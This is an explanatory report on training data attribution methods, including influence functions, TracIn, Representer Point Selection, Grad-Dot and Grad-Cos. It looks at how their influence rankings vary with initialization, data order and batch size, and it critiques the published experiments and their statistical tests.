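# How influence rankings of training examples change with random seed, data order and batch size

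## What do the five methods compute, and what can differ between two training runs?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example affected a machine-learning model's behaviour. Usually, someone wants to know which training examples made the model give a particular output. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that labelled an antelope as a deer. Many of the training images that pushed hardest against the right answer showed an antelope with another animal and were labelled as the other animal, which tells a developer what to fix.

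In the 1970s, statisticians measured how far a single outlier could shift a regression line by fitting the line with and without the outlier. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a fast approximation of that comparison to modern machine learning, and other methods followed. This report covers five methods: influence functions, TracIn, Representer Point Selection, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos. Each one assigns an influence score to a pair made of one training example and one test example, which is the input whose prediction needs explaining. Sorting the training examples by their scores gives an influence ranking for that prediction.

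*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) reported that these influence rankings change when the same network is retrained on the same data with different initial weights, a different data order or a different batch size.

### Loss, gradient, Hessian and leave-one-out influence

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, written together as $\theta$. The loss $L(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the network with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$, which includes both the input and its label. The gradient $\nabla L(z;\theta)$ lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against the gradient in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of those steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

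The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes the curvature of that loss. The parameters can move much farther from the minimum along a flat direction than along a steeply curved one before the training loss rises by a given amount.

With $z$ for the training example, $z'$ for the test example, $\hat\theta$ for the final parameters and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the final parameters after training without $z$, leave-one-out (LOO) influence is

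$$I_{\mathrm{LOO}}(z,z') = L(z';\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z';\hat\theta).$$

The score is positive if the test loss goes up when $z$ is missing, which means that training on $z$ lowered the test loss. All scores below follow this sign convention. Researchers call examples with positive scores proponents, helpful or excitatory, and examples with negative scores opponents, harmful or inhibitory.

A training example's influence score depends on the label attached to the test example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), allows any label, true or not. If the label is the model's prediction, a high score marks a training example that supported that prediction. With the true label, it marks one that supported the correct answer, which differs from the prediction whenever the model was wrong.

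LOO influence is easy to understand, but computing it for $n$ training examples takes $n+1$ training runs. The definition doesn't specify what stays fixed when training without $z$. Karthikeyan and Søgaard keep every setting the same, including the random initial parameters. The five methods avoid retraining altogether.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang replace removal with a very small change of weight. Suppose the example $z$ counts slightly more in the average training loss, by an amount $\epsilon$. The minimum of that loss then moves, and a classical result gives the shift: approximately $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$. Removing $z$ from $n$ examples amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the parameters shift by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test loss gives the predicted change in test loss. Without the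 constant $1/n$, the score is

$$I_{\mathrm{IF}}(z,z') = \nabla L(z';\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z;\hat\theta).$$

The rightmost factor, the training gradient, gives the direction in which $z$ had been holding the parameters, and it tends to be long when the model fits $z$ badly. The inverse Hessian then stretches that vector along flat directions and shrinks it along steep ones. Koh and Liang call this factor the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of $z$. One example can move the parameters a long way where the rest of the data hardly constrains them. The test gradient converts this movement into a change of loss on $z'$.

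Papers write this formula with different signs and scaling. Koh and Liang include a minus sign because their score is the change in test loss from *adding* weight to an example, so a helpful example has a negative score. Karthikeyan and Søgaard use the form above, with neither the minus sign nor the $1/n$. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, keep the minus sign but define LOO as it is defined here, so their two formulas have opposite signs. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses Koh and Liang's sign and then standardizes the scores over the training set, so zero represents the average training example rather than no influence. The factor $1/n$ doesn't affect a ranking because it is the same for every example, but the minus sign reverses the ranking.

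The derivation assumes that $\hat\theta$ is the minimum of the training loss and that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. Their Hessian can have zero or negative curvature in some directions, and then its inverse does not exist or is meaningless. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ before inverting it. Koh and Liang tried this on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters and damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential examples, predicted and measured loss changes had a correlation of 0.86. This was a fairly lenient test, because they measured each change by training the finished network for another 30,000 steps without the example instead of retraining from scratch.

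### TracIn

TracIn involves no hypothetical removal. It does the accounts of the training that actually took place. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with an idealized case in which the network sees one example per step, that is, a batch size of 1. If $\theta_t$ are the parameters before step $t$ and $z_t$ is the example used in that step, then

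$$\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \big[\,L(z';\theta_t)-L(z';\theta_{t+1})\,\big].$$

Each time training uses $z$, its score goes up by the full drop in test loss during that step, or down by the full rise. The scores of all training examples therefore add up exactly to the total fall in test loss between the start and the end of training.

This form is hard to use in practice because the test example must be known before training begins, and because ordinary training averages the gradients of a whole batch of examples at each step, with no obvious way to divide the resulting loss change among them. Pruthi and colleagues therefore approximate each example's contribution. A step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z;\theta_t)$, so for small steps the test loss drops by about $\eta_t\,\nabla L(z';\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_t)$. In a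 batch of $b$ examples, each example gets its own term of this form, divided by $b$. The approximation was close on a small network for handwritten digits, where the approximate and true loss changes per step had a correlation of 0.978.

Following every step of a long training is still too costly, and the version that people actually use needs only $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z;\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z';\theta_{t_i}),$$

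where $\theta_{t_i}$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in the stretch of training before it. Each term estimates how much the test loss would have dropped had the network taken a step on $z$ at that checkpoint. The formula takes no account of when the training really visited $z$. Pruthi and colleagues consider that in a sense an improvement on the ideal form, since the order of visits will be different in another run. The checkpoints themselves still depend on the order, of course.

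(Karthikeyan and Søgaard spell the method "TraceIn".)

TracIn and LOO influence can disagree even without approximation error. If the training set contains two near-identical copies of an example, deleting one changes almost nothing because the model still trains on the other, so LOO influence is close to zero for both. TracIn can assign both copies positive influence because training on each reduced the loss. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage of their method, but the near-zero LOO value is more useful to someone who wants to know what happens when a single example is removed.

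### Representer Point Selection

Representer Point Selection explains a different quantity, the raw score that the network computes for a class before converting its scores into probabilities. That score is a product of the last layer's weights and the features $f$ that the layer below passes up. Yeh and colleagues add to the training loss a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared size of the last layer's weights (so-called L2 regularization). At any point where the gradient of this penalized loss is zero, the last layer's weights must equal a weighted sum of the training examples' features. Put that sum in place of the weights, and the class score $\Phi$ for a test input $x'$ falls apart into one contribution per training example:

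$$\Phi(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, f_i^{\top} f', \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(z_i;\hat\theta)}{\partial \Phi(x_i)}.$$

The influence of training example $i$ is its term $\alpha_i f_i^{\top}f'$. The product $f_i^{\top}f'$ measures the similarity between the features that the last layer receives for the two inputs. The weight $\alpha_i$ depends only on the training example and has one value per class. With the standard classification loss, it is positive for the example's own class, negative for the others, and larger in magnitude when the network fits the example poorly.

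The result is exact if the gradient is zero. Ordinary training stops before the gradient reaches zero, so Yeh and colleagues then fine-tune the last layer with a more precise optimizer. A positive value means that the training example raises the score of a class, which lowers the loss if that class is the correct one. Pruthi and colleagues note that proponents and opponents swap if the network has misclassified the test example and the user looks at the class it predicted.

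### Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos and the family resemblance

The two simplest methods compare the gradients of the two examples at the final parameters:

$$\text{Grad-Dot}(z,z') = \nabla L(z;\hat\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z';\hat\theta), \qquad \text{Grad-Cos}(z,z') = \frac{\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z';\hat\theta)}{\|\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)\|\,\|\nabla L(z';\hat\theta)\|}.$$

Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos both go back to a thought experiment by Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, in which a trained network takes one more training step on $z$. If its output on $z'$ also changes, the network barely distinguishes the two inputs. Charpiat and colleagues used gradients of the network's output rather than the loss, because with noisy labels the loss gradients at the end of training point in random directions. The versions of Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos that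 Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested nevertheless use loss gradients.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, write several of these methods in one notation, which makes it easy to see how they are related. Grad-Dot is a single term of checkpoint TracIn, taken at the last checkpoint and without the learning rate. Influence functions are Grad-Dot with the inverse Hessian inserted between the two gradients. Representer Point Selection is also related. For the last layer's weights alone, Grad-Dot is the feature similarity $f_i^{\top}f'$ multiplied by the loss derivatives of both examples, whereas the representer value includes only the training example's derivative.

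These small differences between the formulas affect the rankings. When Koh and Liang removed the inverse Hessian from their score for a simple model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image was scored as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, although many images with the same label were in fact harmful. Grad-Cos differs from Grad-Dot in ignoring the lengths of the gradients, which keeps its scores between −1 and 1 and stops a few badly fitted training examples with very long gradients from ranking first for many different predictions. In Hanawa and colleagues' experiments, the top-ranked training example belonged to the predicted class 99.6% of the time on average under Grad-Cos and 70.1% under Grad-Dot.

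The methods also differ in how much of the training they look at:

| Method | Parameters it uses | What a positive score means |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Final | Removing the example would raise the test loss |
| TracIn, ideal form | Every step of training | Steps on the example lowered the test loss in total |
| TracIn, checkpoint form | Saved checkpoints | Steps on the example at the checkpoints would have lowered the test loss |
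| Representer Point Selection | Final, with a fine-tuned last layer | The example raised the score of the chosen class |
| Grad-Dot | Final | One more small step on the example would lower the test loss |
| Grad-Cos | Final | As for Grad-Dot, but the size reflects only the angle between the gradients |

Hammoudeh and Lowd call a method static if it needs only the final parameters, and dynamic if it follows the training path. Static methods still depend on the training path, because it determines the final parameters.

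### What can differ between two runs

A training run is one complete training of a model. Almost all neural networks train by some variant of stochastic gradient descent, whose basic step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla L(z;\theta_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch of $b$ training examples used in step $t$. Three things in this formula can vary while the training data stays the same.

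- The initialization is the set of random values $\theta_0$ from which the parameters start.
- The data order decides which examples land in which batch, and when.
- The batch size $b$ decides how many gradients the network averages before it moves. With 1,000 examples, batches of 10 give 100 steps per pass through the data and batches of 50 give only 20.

The initialization and the data order are normally random, and a random seed, a number that the programmer passes to the random number generator, fixes them. A single seed often controls both, so separating their effects requires holding one constant while changing the other, as Karthikeyan and Søgaard did. The programmer chooses the batch size directly.

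A model with one parameter is enough to show the effects of all three. It has two training examples, A with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and B with loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$, which pull $\theta$ towards 1 and −1 respectively. Training starts at $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 and goes through the data once. With A first, $\theta$ moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. With B first, it ends at +0.25. With both in one batch, the gradients cancel and $\theta$ stays at 0. If $\theta$ starts at 1 instead, with A first, it stays at 1 after A and then moves to 0 after B, ending at the same value as the batched run.

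The scores change along with the parameters. For a test example identical to A, the ideal form of TracIn gives A a score of 0.375 when A comes first and about 0.84 when it comes second, even though A itself is the same. The second score is higher because B has just moved the parameter in the wrong direction, so the step on A has more loss to remove.

In this toy example, longer training with shrinking steps would undo the damage, because the loss has a single lowest point, $\theta=0$, and every version would reach it. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and runs that begin or proceed differently can settle in different ones. Nguyen and colleagues note that for deep networks there is no deterministic mapping from a dataset to a trained model. A formula evaluated at $\hat\theta$ therefore uses a different $\hat\theta$ in each run. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that even the random seed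 can significantly affect an example's influence, although they, like most of the literature, omit it from their notation.

### Measuring whether two runs agree

For one test example, each run produces a list of scores, one per training example. Karthikeyan and Søgaard compare two of these lists in three ways.

Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores come to lying on a straight line. It is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 for a perfect rising line and is close to 0 for unrelated lists. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so only the ordering counts. The top-10% overlap is the share of examples that the highest-scored tenths of the two runs have in common. Two unrelated rankings would share 10% by chance. Karthikeyan and Søgaard included the overlap because in real use people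 mostly care about the highly influential examples.

The three measures can give very different impressions of the same pair of runs. Suppose half of 1,000 training examples have an underlying score of +0.8 and the other half have −0.8, and every run adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Similar scores can easily arise in a two-class problem, where training examples from the test example's class have scores of one sign and the rest have scores of the opposite sign.

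The variance of the scores is then $0.8^2 = 0.64$ from the gap between the groups plus $0.2^2 = 0.04$ from noise. Two runs share only the 0.64, so their Pearson correlation is about $0.64/0.68$, or 0.94. Their Spearman correlation is about 0.75. Both runs put the same 500 examples in the upper half, which accounts for three quarters of the variance in ranks, and the order within each half is random. The top 100 all come from the positive group, but which of its 500 members make the top 100 depends only on noise, so the expected overlap between the two runs is $100/500$, or 20%.

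At a Pearson correlation of 0.94, a user who inspected the top 100 examples and then retrained the model would find about 80 of them replaced.

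## How much do the scores change when only one training choice changes?

Karthikeyan and Søgaard ran their experiment on two small image-classification tasks, one from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the other from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten Cyrillic and Latin letters. Each task used only two classes. The MNIST task had 1,000 training images and 200 test images, and the CoMNIST task had about 800 and 200. The model, a small convolutional network (a common type of network for images), classified between 95% and 100% of the images correctly.

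In each comparison, the researchers changed the initialization, the data order or the batch size and held the other two fixed. Four seeds gave four trained networks, which form six pairs. For each pair and each test image, they scored all the training images with both networks and measured how well the two lists of scores agreed. They then averaged the agreement over the test images.

They also measured LOO influence the same way because most earlier work had used it to evaluate the other methods. Including LOO helps explain why the tasks are so small, since scoring 1,000 training images takes 1,001 training runs. Testing a single factor on MNIST with four seeds therefore takes 4,004 runs.

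Two networks that each classify at least 95% of the 200 test images correctly can assign different labels to at most 20 of them (10%). Most of the disagreement between their influence scores is therefore on images that both networks classify the same way.

### A new initialization

When only the initialization changed, the Pearson correlation between the scores from two runs on MNIST was 0.043 for LOO influence, 0.023 for influence functions, 0.782 for checkpoint TracIn and 0.955 for Grad-Cos.

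Squaring the Pearson correlation between two runs' scores gives the share of the variance in one run's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for. That share is about 61% for checkpoint TracIn and 91% for Grad-Cos. It is below 0.2% for LOO influence and influence functions, so the LOO scores from one run give almost no help in predicting those from the next.

Influence functions gave unstable rankings whichever factor changed. In the 2021 experiment, their top-10% overlap was at most 32.77% and their Spearman correlation stayed below 0.07, according to *Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023).

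### A new data order

Changing the data order reduced agreement more for the ideal form of TracIn than for the checkpoint form. This may seem odd, because the checkpoint form is only an approximation of the ideal one.

A likely reason is that the ideal score depends directly on when training used an example, as in the toy model with examples A and B. The checkpoint form ignores this timing, so a new data order can change its scores only by changing the parameters at the checkpoints. The exact scores from one run are therefore a worse guide to the next run than the approximate scores are.

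For most of the methods, a new data order changed the scores no more than a new initialization did. Larger models may behave differently. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the same two factors in language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and finds that data order may add somewhat more variation than initialization. The comparison covers which domains of text supply the examples with the highest and lowest contributions, and these domains were broadly consistent across runs. Unlike the 2021 experiment, it does not show whether the same individual examples ranked highest.

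### A new initialization and a new data order together

Karthikeyan and Søgaard also compared networks that differed in both initialization and data order, with the other training settings fixed. They needed these figures as a baseline for their proposed remedy, which averages the scores of several networks. The baseline rests on 50 pairs of networks per task instead of six. It also gives the most convenient overview of all the methods:

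| Method | MNIST: Pearson | MNIST: Spearman | MNIST: top-10% overlap | CoMNIST: Pearson | CoMNIST: Spearman | CoMNIST: top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO influence | 0.238 | 0.050 | 17.46% | 0.004 | 0.001 | 10.30% |
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 0.035 | 28.86% | 0.001 | 0.003 | 25.32% |
| TracIn, ideal form | 0.411 | 0.485 | 21.88% | 0.241 | 0.566 | 23.19% |
| TracIn, checkpoint form | 0.811 | 0.746 | 62.43% | 0.710 | 0.931 | 61.19% |
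| Representer Point Selection | 0.896 | 0.935 | 67.54% | 0.500 | 0.857 | 62.24% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.759 | 0.604 | 57.83% | 0.532 | 0.937 | 64.53% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.929 | 0.896 | 62.18% | 0.988 | 0.834 | 35.18% |

On CoMNIST, LOO influence scores from different runs agree no better than chance on all three measures. The top tenth of each ranking contains about 80 training images, and two runs share about eight of them, as two random rankings would. On MNIST, the Pearson correlation for LOO is higher than the Spearman correlation, which suggests that a few images with unusually large scores account for most of the slight agreement between runs.

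The checkpoint form of TracIn, Representer Point Selection and Grad-Dot all keep between 57% and 68% of their highest-ranked tenth of training examples from one run to the next, on both tasks. On MNIST, this means 32 to 43 of the 100 highest-ranked images change.

### Why the overlap can be much lower than the correlation

A top-10% overlap of 60% can reflect the same amount of noise as a correlation of 0.8, even though it looks worse. If the scores from two runs follow a bivariate normal distribution, the expected overlap is about 56% at a correlation of 0.8, 69% at 0.9, and 78% at 0.95.

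Representer Point Selection's Pearson correlation of 0.896 on MNIST implies an overlap of about 68%, almost exactly what the experiment found. The rankings from Checkpoint TracIn and Grad-Dot overlap slightly more on MNIST than their Pearson correlations imply. The top of these rankings is no noisier than the rest. Images drop in or out of it because small changes in score move them across a sharp cut-off.

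Bejan and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect without retraining. They changed only the settings of their influence-function approximation for one trained network. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.99, but 3% to 6% of the top tenth changed when they varied the number of eigenvectors (the directions of curvature that the approximation keeps). They attributed these changes to insignificant movements near the cut-off.

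Grad-Cos on CoMNIST doesn't fit this explanation. A Pearson correlation of 0.988 would normally come with an overlap of about 89%, but the measured overlap was 35.18%. The one-factor comparisons show the same mismatch, with a correlation of 0.963 and an overlap of 34.59%.

A likely explanation is that the scores fall into two clusters, one for each class, as in the earlier made-up example with scores near +0.8 and −0.8. Take a two-class network with a single output $f$, which it converts into a probability $p$ that the image belongs to class 1. With the standard loss and a label $y$ of 0 or 1, the gradient of the loss is

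$$\nabla L = (p-y)\,\nabla f.$$

The factor $p-y$ is negative for every image of class 1 and positive for every image of class 0. The product of two loss gradients is therefore

$$\nabla L\cdot\nabla L' = (p-y)(p'-y')\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla f'.$$

If $\nabla f$ and $\nabla f'$ point in roughly the same direction, the score is positive when the two labels match and negative when they don't. Grad-Cos then divides by the lengths of the gradients, which removes the size of $p-y$ and leaves only its sign. The resulting score depends mostly on whether the labels match, and less on how similar the two images are to the network. Labels don't change between runs, so the correlation between runs is bound to be high. A rule that scored images +1 if they shared the test image's class and −1 otherwise would have a correlation of exactly 1 between any two runs, but it couldn't distinguish between images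 of the same class.

The published averages, a Spearman correlation of 0.834 and a 35.18% overlap in the top tenth, are roughly consistent with a simple model in which half the training images belong to the test image's class and rank above the other half in every run. In this model, the split between the classes contributes 0.75 to the Spearman correlation, and the remaining 0.084 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.34 within each class. The top tenth of the whole list is the top fifth of the test image's class. If scores are bell-shaped, a within-class correlation of 0.34 implies that two runs share about 35.5% of that fifth.

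This close match rests only on averages. For MNIST, the same calculation predicts an overlap of about 50%, but the experiment found 62.18%, so the highest-ranked MNIST images were more stable than the simple two-cluster picture implies. Still, the calculation shows that the correlation of 0.988 is compatible with very weak agreement about which images within a class matter.

### Agreement about difficult images

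On CoMNIST, Grad-Dot has a lower Pearson correlation than Grad-Cos, at only 0.532, but a higher top-10% overlap, at 64.53%. Grad-Dot differs from Grad-Cos only in keeping the lengths of the gradients, so the lengths must cause the higher overlap.

Badly fitted examples have large gradients, and an unusual or badly drawn letter will probably be hard to fit in every run. Such letters can reach the top of the ranking each time even if their scores vary a lot, which would lower the Pearson correlation much more than the overlap. Checkpoint TracIn and Representer Point Selection also give more weight to badly fitted examples, and their overlaps on CoMNIST are also above 60%.

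If this is right, some of the stability of these three methods has little to do with the prediction being explained, because the length of a training gradient is the same for every test image. Two runs could rank much the same difficult letters at the top for many different predictions, even if they differed on which letters mattered for a particular prediction. The MNIST results don't support this reading, since Grad-Cos has a slightly higher overlap there than Grad-Dot.

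Results on self-influence, the score of a training example on itself, do fit this. For checkpoint TracIn, self-influence is a sum of squared gradient lengths, so it doesn't depend on the directions of the gradients. Bejan and colleagues trained a question-answering model twice, changing the initialization, data order and batch size together. TracIn self-influence scores computed from a few layers had Spearman correlations of about 0.94 between the two runs and overlaps of 80% to 87%. On a translation task with very noisy data, the correlations were 0.87 to 0.90 and the overlaps were about 64%.

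They conclude that self-influence is considerably more stable than the ordinary influence scores of the 2021 experiment. The contrast is less clear than they suggest, because they compare both of their methods with the 2021 figures for influence functions. Checkpoint TracIn already had overlaps of about 62% in the 2021 baseline, where only initialization and data order changed, so the result on the translation task is hardly an improvement. The models and data also differ, so an exact comparison is impossible.

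### The unusual result for influence functions

For influence functions, the correlation between the rankings from two runs is close to zero on both tasks. The two runs still share 25% to 29% of their top tenth, two and a half to three times as much as expected by chance, which seems strange given the weak correlation.

One possibility is that some training images get scores of large magnitude in every run, but with a sign that changes at random. Such an image could be among the most helpful in one run and among the most harmful in the next. If about 350 of the 1,000 images in MNIST were like this, and each run in effect drew its top 100 from them at random, two runs would share about 29 images and the correlation would be zero.

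Averaging could also produce the same numbers, because a correlation can be negative but an overlap can't. Suppose half of the comparisons had a correlation of +0.8 and an overlap of 56%, and in the other half the rankings were largely reversed, with a correlation of −0.8 and an overlap near zero. The average correlation would be zero and the average overlap about 28%.

The averages can't distinguish these two possibilities, though a histogram of the individual correlations would. In either case, the sign of a score would depend on the seed, which is a problem for anyone using a single run.

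### Are all the methods "extremely sensitive"?

Karthikeyan and Søgaard describe all five methods in their abstract as "extremely sensitive" to initialization, data order and batch size. Their results support this for influence functions and LOO influence. The ideal form of TracIn is almost as sensitive, with an overlap of 22% or 23% and correlations between about 0.2 and 0.6.

That description is too strong for the other methods. Representer Point Selection reached a Spearman correlation of 0.935 on MNIST, which means that two runs ranked the training images in nearly the same order. Checkpoint TracIn and Grad-Dot had correlations above 0.9 on CoMNIST. The paper's conclusion is more qualified than its abstract and says that some methods are more unstable than others, with influence functions among the least stable and Representer Point Selection less affected.

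How much the remaining instability matters depends on how someone uses the ranking. Either run would probably give a developer the same answer about whether the training images from one class tend to support a prediction. But if the developer inspects the 100 highest-ranked images by hand, about a third or more of them would change after retraining, even with the steadier methods. With Grad-Cos on CoMNIST, about two thirds of the top tenth would change, so the word "extremely" seems fair there despite the nearly perfect correlation.

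A method whose rankings agree across runs can still be wrong. Any rule that ignores the trained network, such as the one that scores images by label alone, gives the same ranking every time. So although disagreement between two runs shows that a ranking is unreliable, Representer Point Selection's steadier rankings don't show that it finds the influential examples.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

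The one-factor comparisons use four seeds and have no error bars. The four networks form six pairs, but these give less information than six independent pairs would, because each network appears in three of them. If three networks agreed with one another at 0.9 and the fourth was unrelated to them, the average over the six pairs would be 0.45, and a reader could easily mistake one odd run for general instability. Small numbers of seeds are common in this kind of work. For example, *f-INE* (2025), which proposes a method for estimating influence under training randomness, compares its scores over three seeds.

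For LOO influence on MNIST, the Pearson correlation was 0.043 when only the initialization changed and 0.238 when the data order changed as well. Changing more things should, if anything, lower the correlation, so the gap of 0.2 is probably noise from the small number of runs or from a few images with very large scores. Small differences between methods or between factors are therefore hard to trust. The main contrast on MNIST still holds, since LOO influence shows far less agreement between runs than checkpoint TracIn and Grad-Cos in both sets of results.

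The main text of the paper doesn't give the batch sizes, so the batch-size results are hard to interpret. A change from 10 to 12 is a very different test from a change from 10 to 500. Batch size is easier to control than random seed or data order. Two people who want comparable scores can agree on a batch size, but agreeing on a seed only hides the effect of the random choices.

Influence-function scores depend on the damping constant $\lambda$ as well as on the training run. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $h$, the damped inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient by $1/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.01$, a curvature of −0.009 gives a factor of 1,000 and a curvature of −0.011 gives −1,000, so a tiny difference between two trained networks can reverse a large part of the score. With $\lambda=0.1$, the same two curvatures give factors of 11.0 and 11.2, so the difference barely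 affects the score.

With very large damping, the Hessian hardly matters and the influence-function scores become proportional to Grad-Dot, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.759 on MNIST. Agreement between influence-function scores can therefore range from none to fairly good, depending on the damping constant the user picks. The near-zero correlations are a good reason for caution about influence functions as Karthikeyan and Søgaard computed them, but they don't describe the method at every setting. The drawback of heavier damping is that it removes the correction for curvature.

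It is also unclear whether the paper was peer reviewed. The preprint has a copyright line for the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), but that is weak evidence because the conference's template adds such a line by default. Bejan and colleagues cite the paper as a preprint. The bibliography database DBLP also has an entry for the 2021 preprint, but a conference version would have a separate entry, so this one doesn't rule out a conference version.

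The most serious limit is the choice of tasks. Both have two classes and no more than about 1,000 training images, and the network gets almost everything right. On tasks this easy, many training images are close to interchangeable, so removing one probably has very little effect on any prediction. Even small differences between runs can then be larger than the effect that LOO influence is meant to measure. The agreement might be better on a task where some predictions depend on a handful of unusual training examples. It might also be worse in a larger network, where training has many more ways to reach the same accuracy. We can't tell from results on one small architecture and two easy tasks.

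## Do other models and datasets show the same instability?

Later experiments cover larger image networks, tabular data and text. In some, the scores look like noise, while in others the rank correlation between runs is about 0.9.

### Influence as a random variable

Nguyen and colleagues treat influence as a random variable because training can produce many different models, whether or not the data includes the example $z$. One sample of the LOO influence is the difference in loss on $z'$ between a randomly chosen model trained on the full data and one trained without $z$. The researchers wanted to know whether the mean of these samples is large relative to their spread.

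The researchers trained a two-layer convolutional network ten times and kept the checkpoints from the last five passes through the data, which gave 50 models. They then repeated this with each training example left out in turn. The ten runs started from different initializations in one version of the experiment, while in the other they shared an initialization but shuffled the data differently, so the batches had different contents. The training sets had only 150 images from three MNIST classes and 500 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so the researchers could score every pair of a training image and a test image, 135,000 pairs for MNIST and 250,000 for CIFAR-10.

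For each pair, a t-test compared the mean score with its standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary by chance. The resulting p-value is the probability of a mean at least this far from zero if the true mean were zero. With a sound test, pure noise gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. These are the averages over all pairs:

| Method | MNIST, new initialization | MNIST, new batches | CIFAR-10, new initialization | CIFAR-10, new batches |
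|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO influence | 0.331 | 0.025 | 0.692 | 0.487 |
| Influence functions | 0.352 | <0.001 | 0.575 | 0.484 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.363 | <0.001 | 0.587 | 0.517 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.003 | <0.001 | 0.356 | 0.236 |

Grad-Dot here averages over the late checkpoints, which makes it a form of checkpoint TracIn.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that initialization adds more noise than batch composition. The gap is large on MNIST but uncertain on CIFAR-10, where the paper's appendix gives 0.623 instead of 0.487 for LOO influence with new batches. The higher figure is close to the 0.692 for new initializations. A low p-value with a shared initialization is evidence only that the influence is consistent across networks that start from that point. Another starting point could give a different but equally consistent value.

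### Does influence become noisier in larger models?

The researchers also report that p-values rise with model complexity. For LOO influence on MNIST with new batches, the mean p-value was 0.025 for the two-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger type of image network. They trained the transformer with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and keeps the original ones fixed.

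The evidence that model complexity matters comes almost entirely from the transformer. A three-layer convolutional network, with a mean of 0.370, seems to fall between the two-layer network and the transformer, but the appendix lists this result under new initializations, where the two-layer network already had 0.331. On CIFAR-10, the extra layer made almost no difference (0.687 against 0.692).

The transformer also differs from the other networks in that it was pretrained on other images. After fine-tuning on 500 CIFAR-10 images, it classified 89% of the test images correctly, compared with less than 40% for the convolutional networks. A model that already recognizes most of the objects has less to learn from any single image, so the transformer's high p-values may reflect weaker influence rather than more noise.

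The results for training-set size are just as hard to interpret. On MNIST with new initializations, the mean p-value for LOO influence was 0.058 with 30 training images, 0.714 with 90 and 0.331 with 150. With all 60,000 images it was 0.761, based on a sample of 1,000 pairs. The high value for the full set isn't surprising, because one image among 60,000 should have very little effect, but the rise and fall across the small sets has no obvious explanation.

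### Problems with the t-test

The t-test compares each of the 50 models trained without $z$ with each of the 50 trained on everything. If $\bar\tau$ is the mean of these 2,500 differences in test loss and $s$ is their standard deviation, the test statistic is, apart from its sign,

$$t = \frac{\bar\tau}{s/\sqrt{2500}} = \frac{\bar\tau}{s/50}.$$

This formula treats the 2,500 differences as independent, although they come from only 100 models. Even if all 100 models were independent, the true standard error would be $s/\sqrt{50}$, about seven times larger. Pairs with no influence would then have a mean p-value of about 0.09, and 78% of them would pass the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Late checkpoints from the same run are also very similar, which makes the problem worse. If each set of 50 models carried only as much information as ten independent ones, pure noise would give a mean p-value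 of 0.04, not far above the 0.025 for LOO influence on MNIST.

The test also raises p-values because most of its 2,500 comparisons are between models trained from different random starting points. The description of the experiment implies that each starting point was used to train models both with and without $z$. Some starting points lead to a high test loss either way, and subtracting the two losses from the same starting point would cancel that out. Comparing models from different starting points leaves all the variation between starting points in $s$.

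Suppose the test loss varies between starting points with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing $z$ raises it by exactly 0.001 every time. Ten matched pairs of runs would be enough to detect this effect. But in the formula above, $s$ is about 0.14 and the standard error is 0.0028, so $t$ is 0.35 and the p-value is 0.72.

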